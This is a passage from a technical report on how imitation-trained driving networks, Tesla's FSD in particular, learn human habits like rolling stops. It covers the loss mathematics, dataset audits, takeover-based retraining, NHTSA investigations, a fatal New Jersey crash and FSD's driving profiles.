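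The same data show no difference for rolling stops below 5 mph. The percentages correspond to seven rolling stops and four full stops among the events, a ratio of 1.75. The ratio in the ordinary passes was almost identical. However, eleven events are far too few to rule out even a doubling of the risk.

A car at 5.6 mph has only about 3.5 percent of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, so the greater danger is that the driver will enter the path of a faster vehicle, or reach a pedestrian or cyclist before noticing them. Neither can happen at an empty intersection, so the risk comes from drivers wrongly believing an intersection is empty. Studies that count only passes without traffic leave out most of those cases.

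## How a system trained on drivers comes to break the rules they break

Most recorded passes through an empty stop-sign intersection are rolling stops, so a network trained to imitate such recordings learns mostly to roll. This can happen even if the engineers make no mistakes and the network copies the recordings accurately.

### From recorded clips to a moving car

Each training example, called a state-action pair in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), might match a few seconds of video with the path the driver then took. Developers choose which recordings to keep, and the choice affects what the network can learn about stopping. Footage of a stationary car is repetitive, so they often cut some of it. *ScenarioNet* (2023), which describes a platform that turns recorded traffic into simulations, dropped scenes in which a car from the robotaxi company Waymo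 moved no more than 10 meters, to get rid of long waits at red lights. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) removed repeated frames of a stopped car but kept the moments when it began to brake or move. Either filter would probably keep a brief halt at a stop sign, but a cruder one could remove much of the footage of cars fully stopped at a line.

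Selection can also favor careful driving. Tesla says its network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". In Europe, its trained operators have driven about two million miles by hand to collect what it calls "Golden Manual" data. If these operators stop fully at every sign, their clips raise the share of full stops in the training set, by an amount that depends on how much of the set they supply.

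A network can copy drivers who are not in the developer's car. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) used the paths of nearby cars as extra demonstrations and favored cars that changed direction. This made the trained planner safer in tests, especially when other data was scarce. It also brings in those drivers' habits. Favoring cars that change direction would pick up many right turns, and drivers at rural all-way stops were least likely to slow down properly when turning right.

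During training, the network assigns probabilities to possible actions, and a program adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly those probabilities match what the driver did. On the road, the car acts on the network's output, with no recorded driver to compare it with. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a network on production cars in China that proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds and scores each one. The car starts along the highest-scoring path, and the network plans again a tenth of a second later.

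### The imitation loss and its minimum

For N recorded clips, a standard form of the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log q(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the scene in clip i, aᵢ is what the driver did, and q(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the network gave that action. The loss is minus the average log-probability of the driver's action given the scene. If the network gives the driver's action a probability of 1, the clip adds nothing to the sum. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and one of 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula contains no term for traffic law or safety.

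Suppose that many clips show the same scene, and that drivers took action a in a share p(a) of them. The average loss in that scene splits into two parts:

−Σ p(a) log q(a) = −Σ p(a) log p(a) + Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

The first part depends only on the drivers, so training cannot change it. The second part, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the drivers' shares. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when q(a) = p(a) for every action. The loss is therefore lowest when the network's probabilities match the drivers' shares, including the share who broke the law.

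Calculus gives the same answer when there are only two actions. If a share p of drivers stop and the network assigns stopping a probability q, the slope of the loss is −p/q + (1−p)/(1−q), which is zero exactly when q = p.

A network can reach this minimum only if its output can represent what drivers do. At a stop sign, some drivers stop and others roll, and a network that outputs a single speed cannot represent both. Dagda and colleagues train their network's controls with a different loss, the squared difference between its action and the demonstrator's, which is lowest at the average of the demonstrated actions. The system that Ren and colleagues describe avoids this problem because one of its 32 paths can represent stopping and another rolling.

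### A worked example at a stop sign

In a hypothetical set of clips from an empty all-way stop, drivers stop fully in 0.5 percent of the clips and roll through at exactly 4 mph in the rest. The 0.5 percent is Elluswamy's figure, used here only as an illustration. In this example, all the clips look alike until the driver stops or rolls, so the network cannot tell the two kinds of driver apart. The example also assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss and that the car makes one decision per stop sign.

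How often the car stops depends on how it turns the network's output into an action. A policy that samples actions according to their probabilities comes to a full stop 1 time in 200, as the drivers did. A policy that always takes the most likely action never stops. A policy that predicts the average speed also never stops, and passes the sign at 0.995 × 4 = 3.98 mph, slightly slower than the rolling drivers' 4 mph.

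A developer can change the result without collecting any new data by making each full-stop clip count w times in the loss. The weighted share of full stops, which is what the network then learns, is

0.005w / (0.005w + 0.995)

There are 199 rolling clips for every full stop, so giving each full stop a weight of 199 makes the two groups' total weights equal. To get full stops 99 percent of the time, the developer needs to multiply that weight by 99, which gives w = 19,701.

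| Weight on each full-stop clip | Full stops if the policy samples | Likeliest action | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | Roll | 3.98 mph |
| 15 | 7% | Roll | 3.72 mph |
| 199 | 50% | Tie | 2.00 mph |
| 19,701 | 99% | Stop | 0.04 mph |

A policy that takes the most likely action switches from never stopping to always stopping when the weight passes 199, but one that predicts the average never quite reaches zero, no matter how large the weight is.

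The required weights fall quickly if drivers stop more often. If one driver in five stops fully, a weight of 4 produces full stops half the time, and a weight of 396 produces them 99 percent of the time. That one-in-five rate is closer to the published counts.

Real developers tend to use far smaller weights than 19,701. In *RedLight-VLA* (2026), Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm gave extra weight to clips in which a driver braked or pulled away, with a maximum of 15. They did this because such moments are rare. If hard braking makes up 2 percent of frames, it has a similarly small share of the influence on training, although a missed brake is much more serious than a slightly imperfect cruise. They also gave the model extra training in recognizing traffic lights and stop lines. With both changes, the model's planned path overshot the line at a red light in 6.8 percent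 of cases, down from 7.3 percent, but false stops at green lights rose from 3.2 to 3.9 percent. Heavier weights on full stops could similarly make the car stop where it has no reason to.

The least realistic assumption is that all the clips look alike. A network can detect whether a crossing vehicle is in the way, so it can learn to stop for traffic and roll through when the road is clear, as most people do.

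### Copying errors and copied habits

Researchers have studied how imitation goes wrong for decades, but most of their work concerns failures to copy the driver accurately. ALVINN, a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, steered a van from camera images. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so a recording of one contains few examples of how to get back there. If the network drifts toward the edge, it has little training for that situation and is likely to make another mistake and drift further. Pomerleau added artificially shifted views of the road to the training data to teach ALVINN to recover.

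*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a more general remedy called DAgger. The trained policy acts for a while, an expert supplies the right action for the situations it reached, and the developer adds these examples to the data and trains again. The tests included steering in a kart-racing video game, with a person as the expert.

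A policy can also learn a false cause of the driver's action, a problem that *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) named causal misidentification. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) gives two driving examples from earlier work. In the "inertia problem", a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, so the car might stop correctly at a sign and then never leave. In the "copycat problem", a network that receives a history of observations learns to repeat its last action.

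In all these cases, the policy does something that drivers did not do in the same situation. A network that rolls through an empty intersection at 4 mph, however, has copied drivers correctly. Both kinds of failure can break the same rule, so an evaluator has to compare the car's behavior with the recorded drivers' behavior as well as with the law to tell an error from a copied habit.

The two problems also respond differently to more data. Additional recordings, especially of recoveries and unusual situations, leave the network with fewer unfamiliar states, but they are less certain to stop it from relying on false causes. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* analyzes one copying shortcut that solves the imitation problem exactly and that "no amount of data removes".

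When drivers share a bad habit, more data of the same kind makes the network copy it more faithfully. If 0.5 percent of drivers stop fully, an estimate from 1,000 clips is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. With a million clips, the typical error falls to about 0.007 points, so the network learns much more precisely how rarely people stop. Only clips from drivers with different habits, or a different weighting of the clips, would change the behavior it learns to imitate.

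### Rule violations in driving datasets

Several teams have checked public driving datasets for rule-breaking. The most detailed recent audit, *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), covers 103,288 recorded scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving software. The human driver failed the lane-keeping test in 9,982 scenes (9.7 percent), the traffic-light test in 2,156 and the driving-direction test in 876. A car failed the lane-keeping test if it stayed more than half a meter from the center of its lane for 20 consecutive time steps outside intersections.

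Some of these failures were probably sensible driving. *ScenarioNet* describes recordings in which a car left the drivable area to get around cones or barriers, and a driver who passes a parked truck may have to leave the lane center for several seconds. NAVSIM's creators therefore added a rule that does not penalize software for a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene, but they warned that the rule could hide important failures.

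Guo and colleagues found that the scoring rule had also been used in training. A program that makes training labels for NAVSIM checks 16,384 candidate paths in each scene, and if the human driver failed a test, it marks every candidate as passing that test. In the typical scene with a lane-keeping failure, 14,391 of the candidates had failed before the program changed their labels. A planner trained on these labels receives no signal that those paths are worse. This passes on a habit less directly than copying the driver's path, because the driver's violation removes the penalty for every other path as well.

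Violations of other rules can be more common. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a dataset recorded by drones above signalized intersections in several Chinese cities, labels red-light running by motor vehicles. The two highest rates were 18.06 and 14.04 percent, both at sites in Chongqing. A network trained mainly on those two sites would learn very different behavior at red lights from one trained on the NAVSIM scenes.

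Older audits found frequent but mostly small violations. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022), Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues examined drivers in Waymo's motion dataset, which comes from six American cities. Drivers kept strictly to the speed limit more than 60 percent of the time and rarely exceeded it by more than about 25 percent. The researchers excluded vehicles traveling below 80 percent of the limit, so the figure describes drivers who were able to speed. Just over half of drivers always kept the recommended three-second gap to the car ahead. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) likewise found that people on German motorways broke formal rules to varying degrees.

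### When the proxy fails

The developer wants the system to drive safely and legally, but training optimizes the average log-probability of the actions recorded from human drivers. Agreement with those drivers is a proxy for safe and legal driving. The proxy fails in a scene when changing the policy to match the drivers more closely makes the driving less safe or less lawful.

The worked example fits this definition. On the unweighted clips, a policy that stops fully 99 percent of the time has a loss of 4.58, and one that stops fully 0.5 percent of the time has a loss of 0.03. Training that moves the network from the first policy to the second cuts the loss by more than 99 percent and raises the share of unlawful passes from 1 percent to 99.5 percent.

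How often a trained policy repeats a bad habit depends partly on how common the habit is among drivers. If 2 percent of drivers run a certain red light, a policy that samples actions in proportion to how often drivers take them runs it 2 percent of the time, but one that always takes the most likely action stops every time. Always taking the most likely action would remove minority habits, including most red-light running, but would make the policy repeat a majority habit such as the rolling stop every time.

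Copying human drivers mostly teaches a network to drive safely and legally, because drivers usually stay on the road, stop for red lights and avoid the car ahead. In the NAVSIM audit, the human driver failed the test for at-fault collisions in only 10 of the 103,288 scenes, partly because the benchmark's creators had screened scenes with an earlier score that counted collisions. That score ignored traffic lights and lane keeping, yet about 98 percent of the scenes contained no traffic-light failure.

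Teslarati quoted Elluswamy as arguing that networks trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value". This is plausible for the puddle example in his conference talk, where a driver weighs comfort against a small risk. But recordings capture what people do, which at a stop sign is often something they would not want every car to do near their own children. A driver who rolls through the sign also checks for traffic and pedestrians, but may do so by turning their head, which the outside cameras do not record. The network can then learn the driver's speed from the clip without learning to look as carefully.

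### Violations by trained policies

Trained policies break plenty of rules in tests, but few tests can distinguish a copied habit from an ordinary error. The clearest evidence that human violations affect a trained model comes from Guo and colleagues. They took a planner trained on the forgiving labels and tested it in new scenes where the human driver had failed at lane keeping. In the median scene, the planner had about a 71 percent chance of ranking a path that kept its lane above one that did not. The chance was 98 percent in comparable scenes where the driver had passed.

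The team then trained the planner a little further with either the published labels or the original ones. In scenes where the driver had failed at least one of five tests, the original labels raised its lane-keeping score by 2.5 to 3.5 points more than the published ones did. But the planner's successive plans became less consistent, and its overall score showed no clear difference. The labels therefore had a modest effect, at least after so little extra training.

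Dagda and colleagues checked an imitation-trained policy against selected rules from the UK Highway Code. It passed 92.9 percent of checks overall but only 43.6 percent of the speed checks on icy roads, which the researchers attribute to demonstrations that did not always follow the rules. It also failed every check that required it to slow down for a pedestrian who had priority. The demonstrator was an automated agent in a simulator, programmed to react to red lights and obstacles ahead, so the policy cannot have learned these faults from people. Some of the "icy" roads may only have been wet, because the researchers collected the data in clear and rainy weather and used another model to classify road conditions from the images.

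Even a harmless habit can become dangerous when a network copies it. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zimmerlin and colleagues, who adjusted how a simulated expert braked for pedestrians. The change did not affect how often the expert hit pedestrians, but policies trained on the new braking style hit about a quarter as many as those trained on the old one.

Even recent driving models can fail to stop at stop signs. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested two public models at intersections with stop signs. One stopped before the line in 10 percent of cases and the other never did. Training on examples of correct stopping raised the rates to 90 and 67 percent. Although the low starting rates resemble the worked example, the experiment does not show how much of the failure came from drivers' habits.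 The researchers had inserted the signs into reconstructions of real streets, and the models may have failed to recognize them or to connect them with stopping.

Other benchmarks also leave the cause of violations uncertain. In *TrafficSignBench* (2026), standard planners scored 2.9 to 9.0 percent on a combined measure of obeying a sign and reaching the destination. Training aimed at the rules raised the score for signs about obstacles from 3.7 to 90.8 percent. Simulator tests in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) found 1.54 stop-sign violations per kilometer for one system on a particular set of routes and none for two others. Copied human habits would explain such a large gap only if the systems had learned from very different drivers.

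### Feedback after release

A learned system can also learn to roll through stops after it reaches customers. Suppose the car makes a full stop at an empty intersection and the driver, who would have rolled through, presses the accelerator or takes over. If the developer treats such interventions as evidence that the car drove badly and trains the system to reduce them, the system learns to make fewer full stops.

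Training a system to minimize driver interventions can distort its behavior more than imitation does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that drivers intervene after 5 percent of full stops and 1 percent of rolling stops. If the system stops fully at a share q of stop signs, drivers intervene at 1 + 4q percent of them. Interventions fall as q falls, so the best policy by this measure never stops fully, even if some drivers would have. The incentive reverses if drivers brake for rolling stops more often than they hurry the car through full ones. The interviews with Tesla users suggest that at least some owners find full stops tiresome, but they do not show how often those owners intervene.

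The best-documented example of training on interventions comes from China. Ren and colleagues, including a corresponding author at the carmaker Changan, retrained a driving model on 11,162 real takeovers by ordinary drivers and safety testers in production cars. The method treats the six seconds before a takeover as a negative example and looks for a better path, which may be the driver's own correction moved earlier. In reconstructed traffic scenes, the model's success rate rose from 70.87 to 81.60 percent, compared with 75.30 percent for a version that only imitated the takeover recordings.

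Most of those takeovers concerned navigation, lane changes and obstacles, so the experiment is not evidence about stop signs. The researchers do warn that drivers sometimes take over when the car's plan was reasonable, and that copying them can discourage a suitable maneuver. Their method therefore changes the training target only if another path scores clearly higher. But the scores come partly from takeovers, so a complaint that many drivers share could still change the target. The reported tests used reconstructed scenes and do not establish that Changan sent the retrained model to customers. *TakeAD* (2025) uses expert takeovers in a similar way, first as examples to imitate and then as preferences between better and worse driving.

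Tesla collects the kind of information it would need to train FSD to avoid interventions. Michell (2026) reported in *Tesla cambia su sistema FSD* that by June 2026, FSD required drivers to give a reason for every intervention. According to Electrek, the company's primary measure of progress has been "miles between necessary disengagement". Neither report shows that Tesla trains FSD this way. A takeover by a driver who was merely impatient at a stop sign might also not count as "necessary". If Tesla separates those takeovers from the ones that prevented a collision or a traffic violation, it can use the second group without teaching the car to hurry.

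## Full stops in Tesla's learned driving system since 2023

Tesla's end-to-end system had trouble with full stops before customers received it. In an August 2023 broadcast, Musk said that version 12 had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. During the same broadcast, the car slowed for a stop sign, then crossed the painted stop line and continued without stopping.

### The August 2023 demonstration

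Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* describes a drive through Palo Alto. Musk said that barely 5 percent of drivers stop completely at stop signs, and Elluswamy corrected the figure to 0.5 percent. According to Kothari, Musk explained that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it.

These statements come from Tesla, and Musk made them while promoting the software. The regulator was presumably NHTSA, which six months earlier had requested a recall partly over incomplete stops.

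Neither account describes the artificial training. Tesla could have added clips of full stops, given more weight to the ones it already had, or created examples in its simulator. Any of these would change what the network learned without adding a stop-sign rule to the code, so Musk's two statements are compatible. The statements also suggest that a network trained only on Tesla's ordinary clips would have rolled through stop signs, as predicted in the worked example. But neither account includes measurements from before and after the extra training.

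The car also seemed to have trouble with a red light and almost drove through it before Musk intervened. A copied habit is a less likely explanation here, because drivers run red lights much less often than they roll through stop signs. In the NAVSIM recordings, the human driver failed the traffic-light test in about 2 percent of scenes.

### Telling a copied habit from other failures

A learned system that rolls past a stop sign may have copied a habit, missed the sign or made a planning error, and each cause should leave different evidence. If it copied a habit, the network detected the sign and then drove as the recorded drivers did. If it missed the sign, the network detected it too late or not at all. If it made a planning error, the network detected the sign but planned a path that matched neither the law nor the recorded drivers' behavior, for instance by braking too late and overshooting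 the line.

| Evidence | Copied habit | Missed sign | Planning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's record of what it detected | Includes the sign | Lacks the sign, or has it late | Includes the sign |
| Speed at an empty intersection | Close to that of recorded drivers | Little or no slowing for the sign | Differs from that of recorded drivers |
| Where it happens | At most similar intersections | Where signs are hidden or unusual | Often in particular layouts |
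| Effect of training on full stops only | Rolling mostly disappears | Little change, unless recognition also improves | Uncertain |

The detection record is harder to interpret in an end-to-end system than in a program with separate modules, because the network's list of detected signs does not control the car. If the screen showed a stop sign, the network detected it in the video but may not have used it to plan the car's speed. One way to check is to erase the sign from the recorded video and rerun the network. If the planned speed stays the same, the sign was not affecting it.

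Comparing the car's speed with drivers' speeds requires recordings of people at the same intersection or very similar ones. Even a close match would not prove imitation, because a car that brakes a little late can also cross the line at 4 mph. The most direct test is to train the same network twice, once with clips of rolling stops and once without them, and compare the results. Guo and colleagues did something similar with the labels for a public dataset, but only Tesla can run this test on FSD.

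The causes can also combine. If drivers slowed by about the same amount at intersections with and without stop signs, training would do little to teach the network to recognize the signs. It would then miss signs because of the habit in its training data.

In the 2023 demonstration, the car slowed before it crossed the line, so it probably did not miss the sign completely. Musk's explanation suggests that it had copied a habit that the extra training had not fully removed. But the car may have slowed for the intersection rather than the sign, or braked too late, and a single pass filmed on a phone cannot rule out either.

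### The drivers Tesla chooses to copy

Tesla trains its network on only some of its customers' driving. In the 2023 biography *Elon Musk*, Walter Isaacson reported that Tesla employed people to grade clips of customers driving. Musk told the graders to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do. A Tesla engineer, Dhaval Shroff, told Isaacson that the company used human driving only when the person had handled the situation well. Musk also said during the broadcast that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve the driving.

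Grading should remove much bad driving, such as harsh braking or drifting out of the lane. It is less likely to remove a habit that the graders share. An Uber passenger is unlikely to take away a star for rolling through an empty intersection at 3 mph, and some would prefer that to a full stop.

The effect of grading depends on how much more often graders accept full stops than rolling stops, and is calculated the same way as for clip weights. Suppose one driver in five stops fully when the road is clear. If graders accept both kinds of clip equally often, full stops remain at 20 percent of the training examples, however strict the graders are about everything else. The share rises to 33 percent if they accept full stops twice as often as rolling stops, and to 50 percent if they accept them four times as often.

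In its evidence for European approval, Tesla lists smoothness, safe following distances, and obedience to traffic rules and signals among the "natural emergent properties" of imitating safe human driving. But Musk said in 2023 that full stops needed special training. Both statements could be true if imitation teaches the network most traffic rules but not the ones that good drivers commonly break.

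The trained operators who record training data for Tesla had driven 1,953,566 miles by hand in Europe, including about 202,000 in Germany, 183,000 in the United Kingdom and 160,000 in France. Nearly half of those miles were on highways, where stop signs are rare, and about 0.7 million were on urban and local streets. By comparison, European customers drove 8.9 billion miles by hand in 2025 in Teslas with active safety features. However, Tesla uses only a small, selected part of customers' driving, so the operators' share of the training set could be much larger than their share of the miles.

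Suppose the operators stop fully at every sign, while customers do so one time in five. If the operators supply 10 percent of the clips from empty stop-sign intersections, full stops make up 28 percent of the examples. The operators must supply 37.5 percent of the clips for full stops to make up half of the examples, and nearly 99 percent for full stops to make up 99 percent.

This calculation assumes that the network cannot distinguish the two groups of clips. But the operators' clips show European road markings and license plates. A network could learn to stop fully in Munich and still roll through intersections in Palo Alto, where most of its examples came from customers.

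### Route tests in six European cities

Tesla tested FSD on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome between June 1 and November 27, 2025. The routes were 28 to 57 kilometers long, and Tesla chose them because they contained many difficult features. It had not trained the system on them. Safety drivers completed 611 runs, which included over 230,000 tests, each an encounter with a feature such as a roundabout, crosswalk or stop sign.

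| Feature | Passed | Tests | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 47,313 | 47,474 | 99.7% |
| Intersection | 72,658 | 73,230 | 99.2% |
| Traffic light | 33,178 | 34,024 | 97.5% |
| Highway exit | 810 | 861 | 94.1% |
| Stop sign | 2,516 | 2,707 | 92.9% |
| Bus lane to avoid | 1,234 | 1,329 | 92.9% |

Stop signs and bus lanes had the lowest pass rates of the 24 features Tesla listed. The car failed about nine times as often at stop signs as at intersections in general. Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical.

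A failure means the safety driver took over, so the pass rate does not measure how often the car stopped fully. Tesla's criteria call for a complete stop at a stop sign, and for the driver to intervene if the car is about to break the law. But until a slowing car reaches the line, the driver can hardly be sure that it will not stop. At 4 mph, the car covers the last six feet in about a second. By the time the driver reacts, the car has made the rolling stop, and there is little reason to take over if the road is clear. Some of the 2,516 passes may therefore have been rolling stops.

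The 191 failures may also include takeovers for other reasons, such as the car failing to give way after stopping. Tesla's results table does not list the car's lowest speed before the line in each test, which would show how often it stopped fully.

Stop signs and bus lanes had the lowest scores, possibly because the system copied drivers who are tempted to break those rules. The scores could also reflect difficulty recognizing signs and markings that differ between countries, or a safety driver who was stricter about these features because the legal requirement is so definite. Highway exits scored almost as badly, and missing an exit is usually a mistake in reading the road or choosing a lane rather than a copied habit.

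The detailed results suggest that a few difficult places caused many of the failures. Tesla lists its daytime tests in six unlabeled blocks, apparently one per city, and four of them include stop signs. The pass rates in those four were 98.6, 97.7, 91.8 and 88.1 percent. The block with the lowest rate had 69 of the 121 daytime failures at stop signs and 58 of the 61 in bus lanes.

That block contains 582 stop-sign tests and 97 highway-entry tests, which is consistent with 97 runs along a route with six stop signs. If so, every failure in the block could have come from one sign where the driver took over on 69 of the 97 runs. Tesla's confidence interval for the overall stop-sign rate, 91.9 to 93.9 percent, assumes that the tests are independent. Repeated runs past the same few signs are not independent, so the uncertainty about how FSD would do at other European stop signs is greater than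 the interval suggests.

Failures concentrated in a few places would suggest missed signs or planning errors, because a copied habit should appear at most similar intersections. But a safety driver might let a copied rolling stop pass, so these tests are better at finding places where the system misses signs or plans badly than at finding habits it has learned from people.

### NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations

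On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), it covers every Tesla equipped with FSD, an estimated 2,882,566 cars. The agency began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, and listed no deaths.

In 18 complaints and one media report, people alleged that a Tesla using FSD did not stop fully at a red light, did not stay stopped, or misread the signal. Tesla also reported six crashes in which a car using FSD entered an intersection on red and collided with other vehicles, and four of these caused injuries. In at least some of the incidents, the car stopped completely and then drove into the intersection while the light was still red.

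A copied habit does not explain that behavior well, since few drivers wait at a red light and then go straight through it. The network may have misread the signal or responded to a light meant for another lane. It could also have learned the wrong cause for a correct action. Many American recordings show drivers stopping at a red light and then legally turning right. A network that learned to go after stopping, without connecting this to the turn, would also go when it was heading straight.

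Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there. The repetition suggests that something about that intersection, such as the position of its signals or an error in the map, caused the system's errors.

The other common complaint was driving on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA had two crash reports, 18 complaints and two media reports of cars that entered opposing lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite the signs. Imitation is more plausible for some of these, because drivers do cross a center line to get around an obstacle, as in Elluswamy's puddle example. A car that turns into a road past wrong-way signs has more likely missed the signs or planned badly. The agency's summary does not give enough detail to count each kind of incident.

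Other reports described cars going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a through lane. The February 2023 recall had covered the first fault. That recall came before the end-to-end system, so imitation is not needed to explain the fault, although a learned system could have picked it up again from drivers.

NHTSA can find a defect without deciding whether FSD learned a violation from people. In this investigation, it is mainly examining whether the car acts so unexpectedly that the driver cannot supervise it. The cause matters more for the repair, because better recognition of traffic lights would not fix a car that recognizes the light but copies drivers who ignore it.

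In a letter of December 3, 2025, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for some of the evidence that would identify the cause. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. For each crash, it requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to show which signals, signs and markings the car perceived, whether it perceived them correctly and whether they conflicted with the map. It also had to cover the car's planned movement, what the screen showed and what the driver did.

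Investigators should be able to use these records to distinguish most missed signals from planning errors. The records are less useful for identifying copied habits, because the timeline does not cover the training data or how people drive at the same place. If the car perceived a red light correctly and planned to go anyway, investigators would still need that information to learn whether it was imitating human drivers.

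Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026, but the company asked for more time. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records that Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could process about 300 a day. The records came from a keyword search and many were unrelated to traffic violations, so the number is not a count of incidents. NHTSA moved the deadline to February 23. Sources told Electrek (2026) that the agency had presented the extension as a "final accommodation".

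In February, NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline for supplying video and vehicle data to March 9. In early March, it extended the deadline for describing Tesla's tests and software changes to April 13. On March 20, it agreed to a series of dates for the crash timelines and their supporting data, ending on April 17. At that point, the agency was still waiting for the evidence that bears most directly on the causes, and the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage.

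It was one of three federal investigations involving FSD that Electrek counted that month. Another began in October 2024 and concerns how FSD detects and responds to poor visibility. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the next stage, after identifying nine incidents, one of them fatal. Failing to see the road through glare or fog is a perception problem, which can be explained without reference to learned human habits.

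### The fatal crash at a New Jersey stop sign

On July 6, 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The Civic's driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field, died, and the four people in the Tesla suffered moderate injuries. Local reports did not mention driver-assistance software. In September 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA.

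A federal order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. In its report, Tesla identified a 2019 Model 3 and marked the system as "Verified Engaged", which according to Lambert means Tesla had confirmed from the car's own data that the system was on. But Tesla redacted parts of the report, and the public record does not show whether the system was FSD or the older Autopilot. The 58 incidents in NHTSA's opening count for PE25012 included no deaths, so this crash was apparently not among them.

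Whether the car was using basic Autopilot or FSD affects what the crash can show about learned driving. Basic Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed but does not stop for stop signs. If only Autopilot was on, the software did not copy a habit or miss a sign it was designed to stop for. The driver was responsible for stopping and may have expected the car to do it. If FSD was on and the owner had kept it up to date, a learned network was probably driving, because version 12 had replaced the old city-street code the year before.

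In some crashes, the car's maneuver helps identify which system was in use. Electrek concluded that a 2026 Model Y in another fatal crash was very likely using FSD because it was turning left across traffic, which basic Autopilot cannot do. Lambert's account of the New Jersey crash describes no such maneuver by the Tesla.

Even if FSD was on, this does not look like an ordinary rolling stop. The death and the injuries in both cars suggest the Tesla was moving well above walking pace, although the Civic's speed also contributed to the impact. Most drivers wait when another vehicle is crossing, including many who would roll through if the road were clear, so a car that copied them accurately should have braked for the Civic. A missed sign, a failure to detect the Civic or a misjudgment of its path all seem more likely than a copied habit, but the public evidence cannot establish any of them.

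Other cases have similar gaps. Reporters are matching Tesla's redacted filings to fatal crashes in the news for Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further matches in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Another crash on the list involved a Model 3 traveling at 104 mph in Clute, Texas (Electrek, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash*). In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) had published a letter to NHTSA criticizing "dangerous gaps" in the agency's safety data on autonomous vehicles.

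For the New Jersey crash, Tesla reported that it holds data from the car's event recorder and its wireless transmissions. The software version would show whether a learned system was driving. The speed and braking records would show whether the car slowed for the sign, and any driver inputs would show whether a person was pressing the accelerator. If the car did not slow, the leading explanation would be that it missed the sign. If it slowed and then pulled out in front of the Civic, investigators would need to know whether it had detected the Civic.

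## Driving profiles and speed settings

A Tesla owner can also choose how closely the car follows traffic rules. Since 2021, FSD has offered settings that make it drive more cautiously or more aggressively, and some have permitted rolling stops or speeding.

### Chill, Average and Assertive

Version 10.3 of FSD Beta introduced three driving profiles in October 2021. According to the on-screen descriptions, Chill left a larger gap to the car ahead and changed lanes for speed less often. Average left a medium gap and might make rolling stops. Assertive left a smaller gap, changed lanes more often, stayed in passing lanes, and might also make rolling stops.

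Press coverage in January 2022 focused on the Assertive profile, but Average also allowed rolling stops. A driver who wanted a full stop at every sign had to use Chill, which also kept larger gaps and changed lanes less often. Each profile combined several habits, so a driver who picked Assertive for the lane changes got rolling stops as well. Choosing Assertive or Average was therefore weak evidence that the driver wanted the car to roll through stop signs.

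The profile was only one of the function's seven conditions, and the recall ended the choice by removing rolling stops from every profile.

### From Sloth to Mad Max

American owners now choose between the Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max profiles. These range from driving under the speed limit to "exceeding it most aggressively", as Just Auto put it. Tesla's release notes describe Mad Max as faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes.

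Version 14, released in October 2025, also removed the setting that let drivers choose how far above the limit the car could go. A columnist at Electrek complained that a driver who was comfortable at 10 km/h over the limit could no longer enter that number and had to pick a profile instead. The columnist found Sloth and Chill too slow and usually kept the car in Standard. With a profile such as Hurry, Tesla decides how far the car exceeds the limit, so the driver has less idea how much speeding to expect.

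NHTSA asked Tesla for information about Mad Max soon after its release. The agency told Reuters in October 2025 that the human driver was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. As with the rolling-stop function, the driver's responsibility does not determine whether the design is safe.

Tesla has published little about how a profile changes the way a learned network drives. Ordinary code could raise or lower the maximum speed while the network does the rest. Alternatively, engineers could label the training clips by how fast people drove and give the network the label as an extra input. Training would then match the network's probabilities to the behavior of the drivers in each group, and choosing a fast profile would make the car imitate the fast group.

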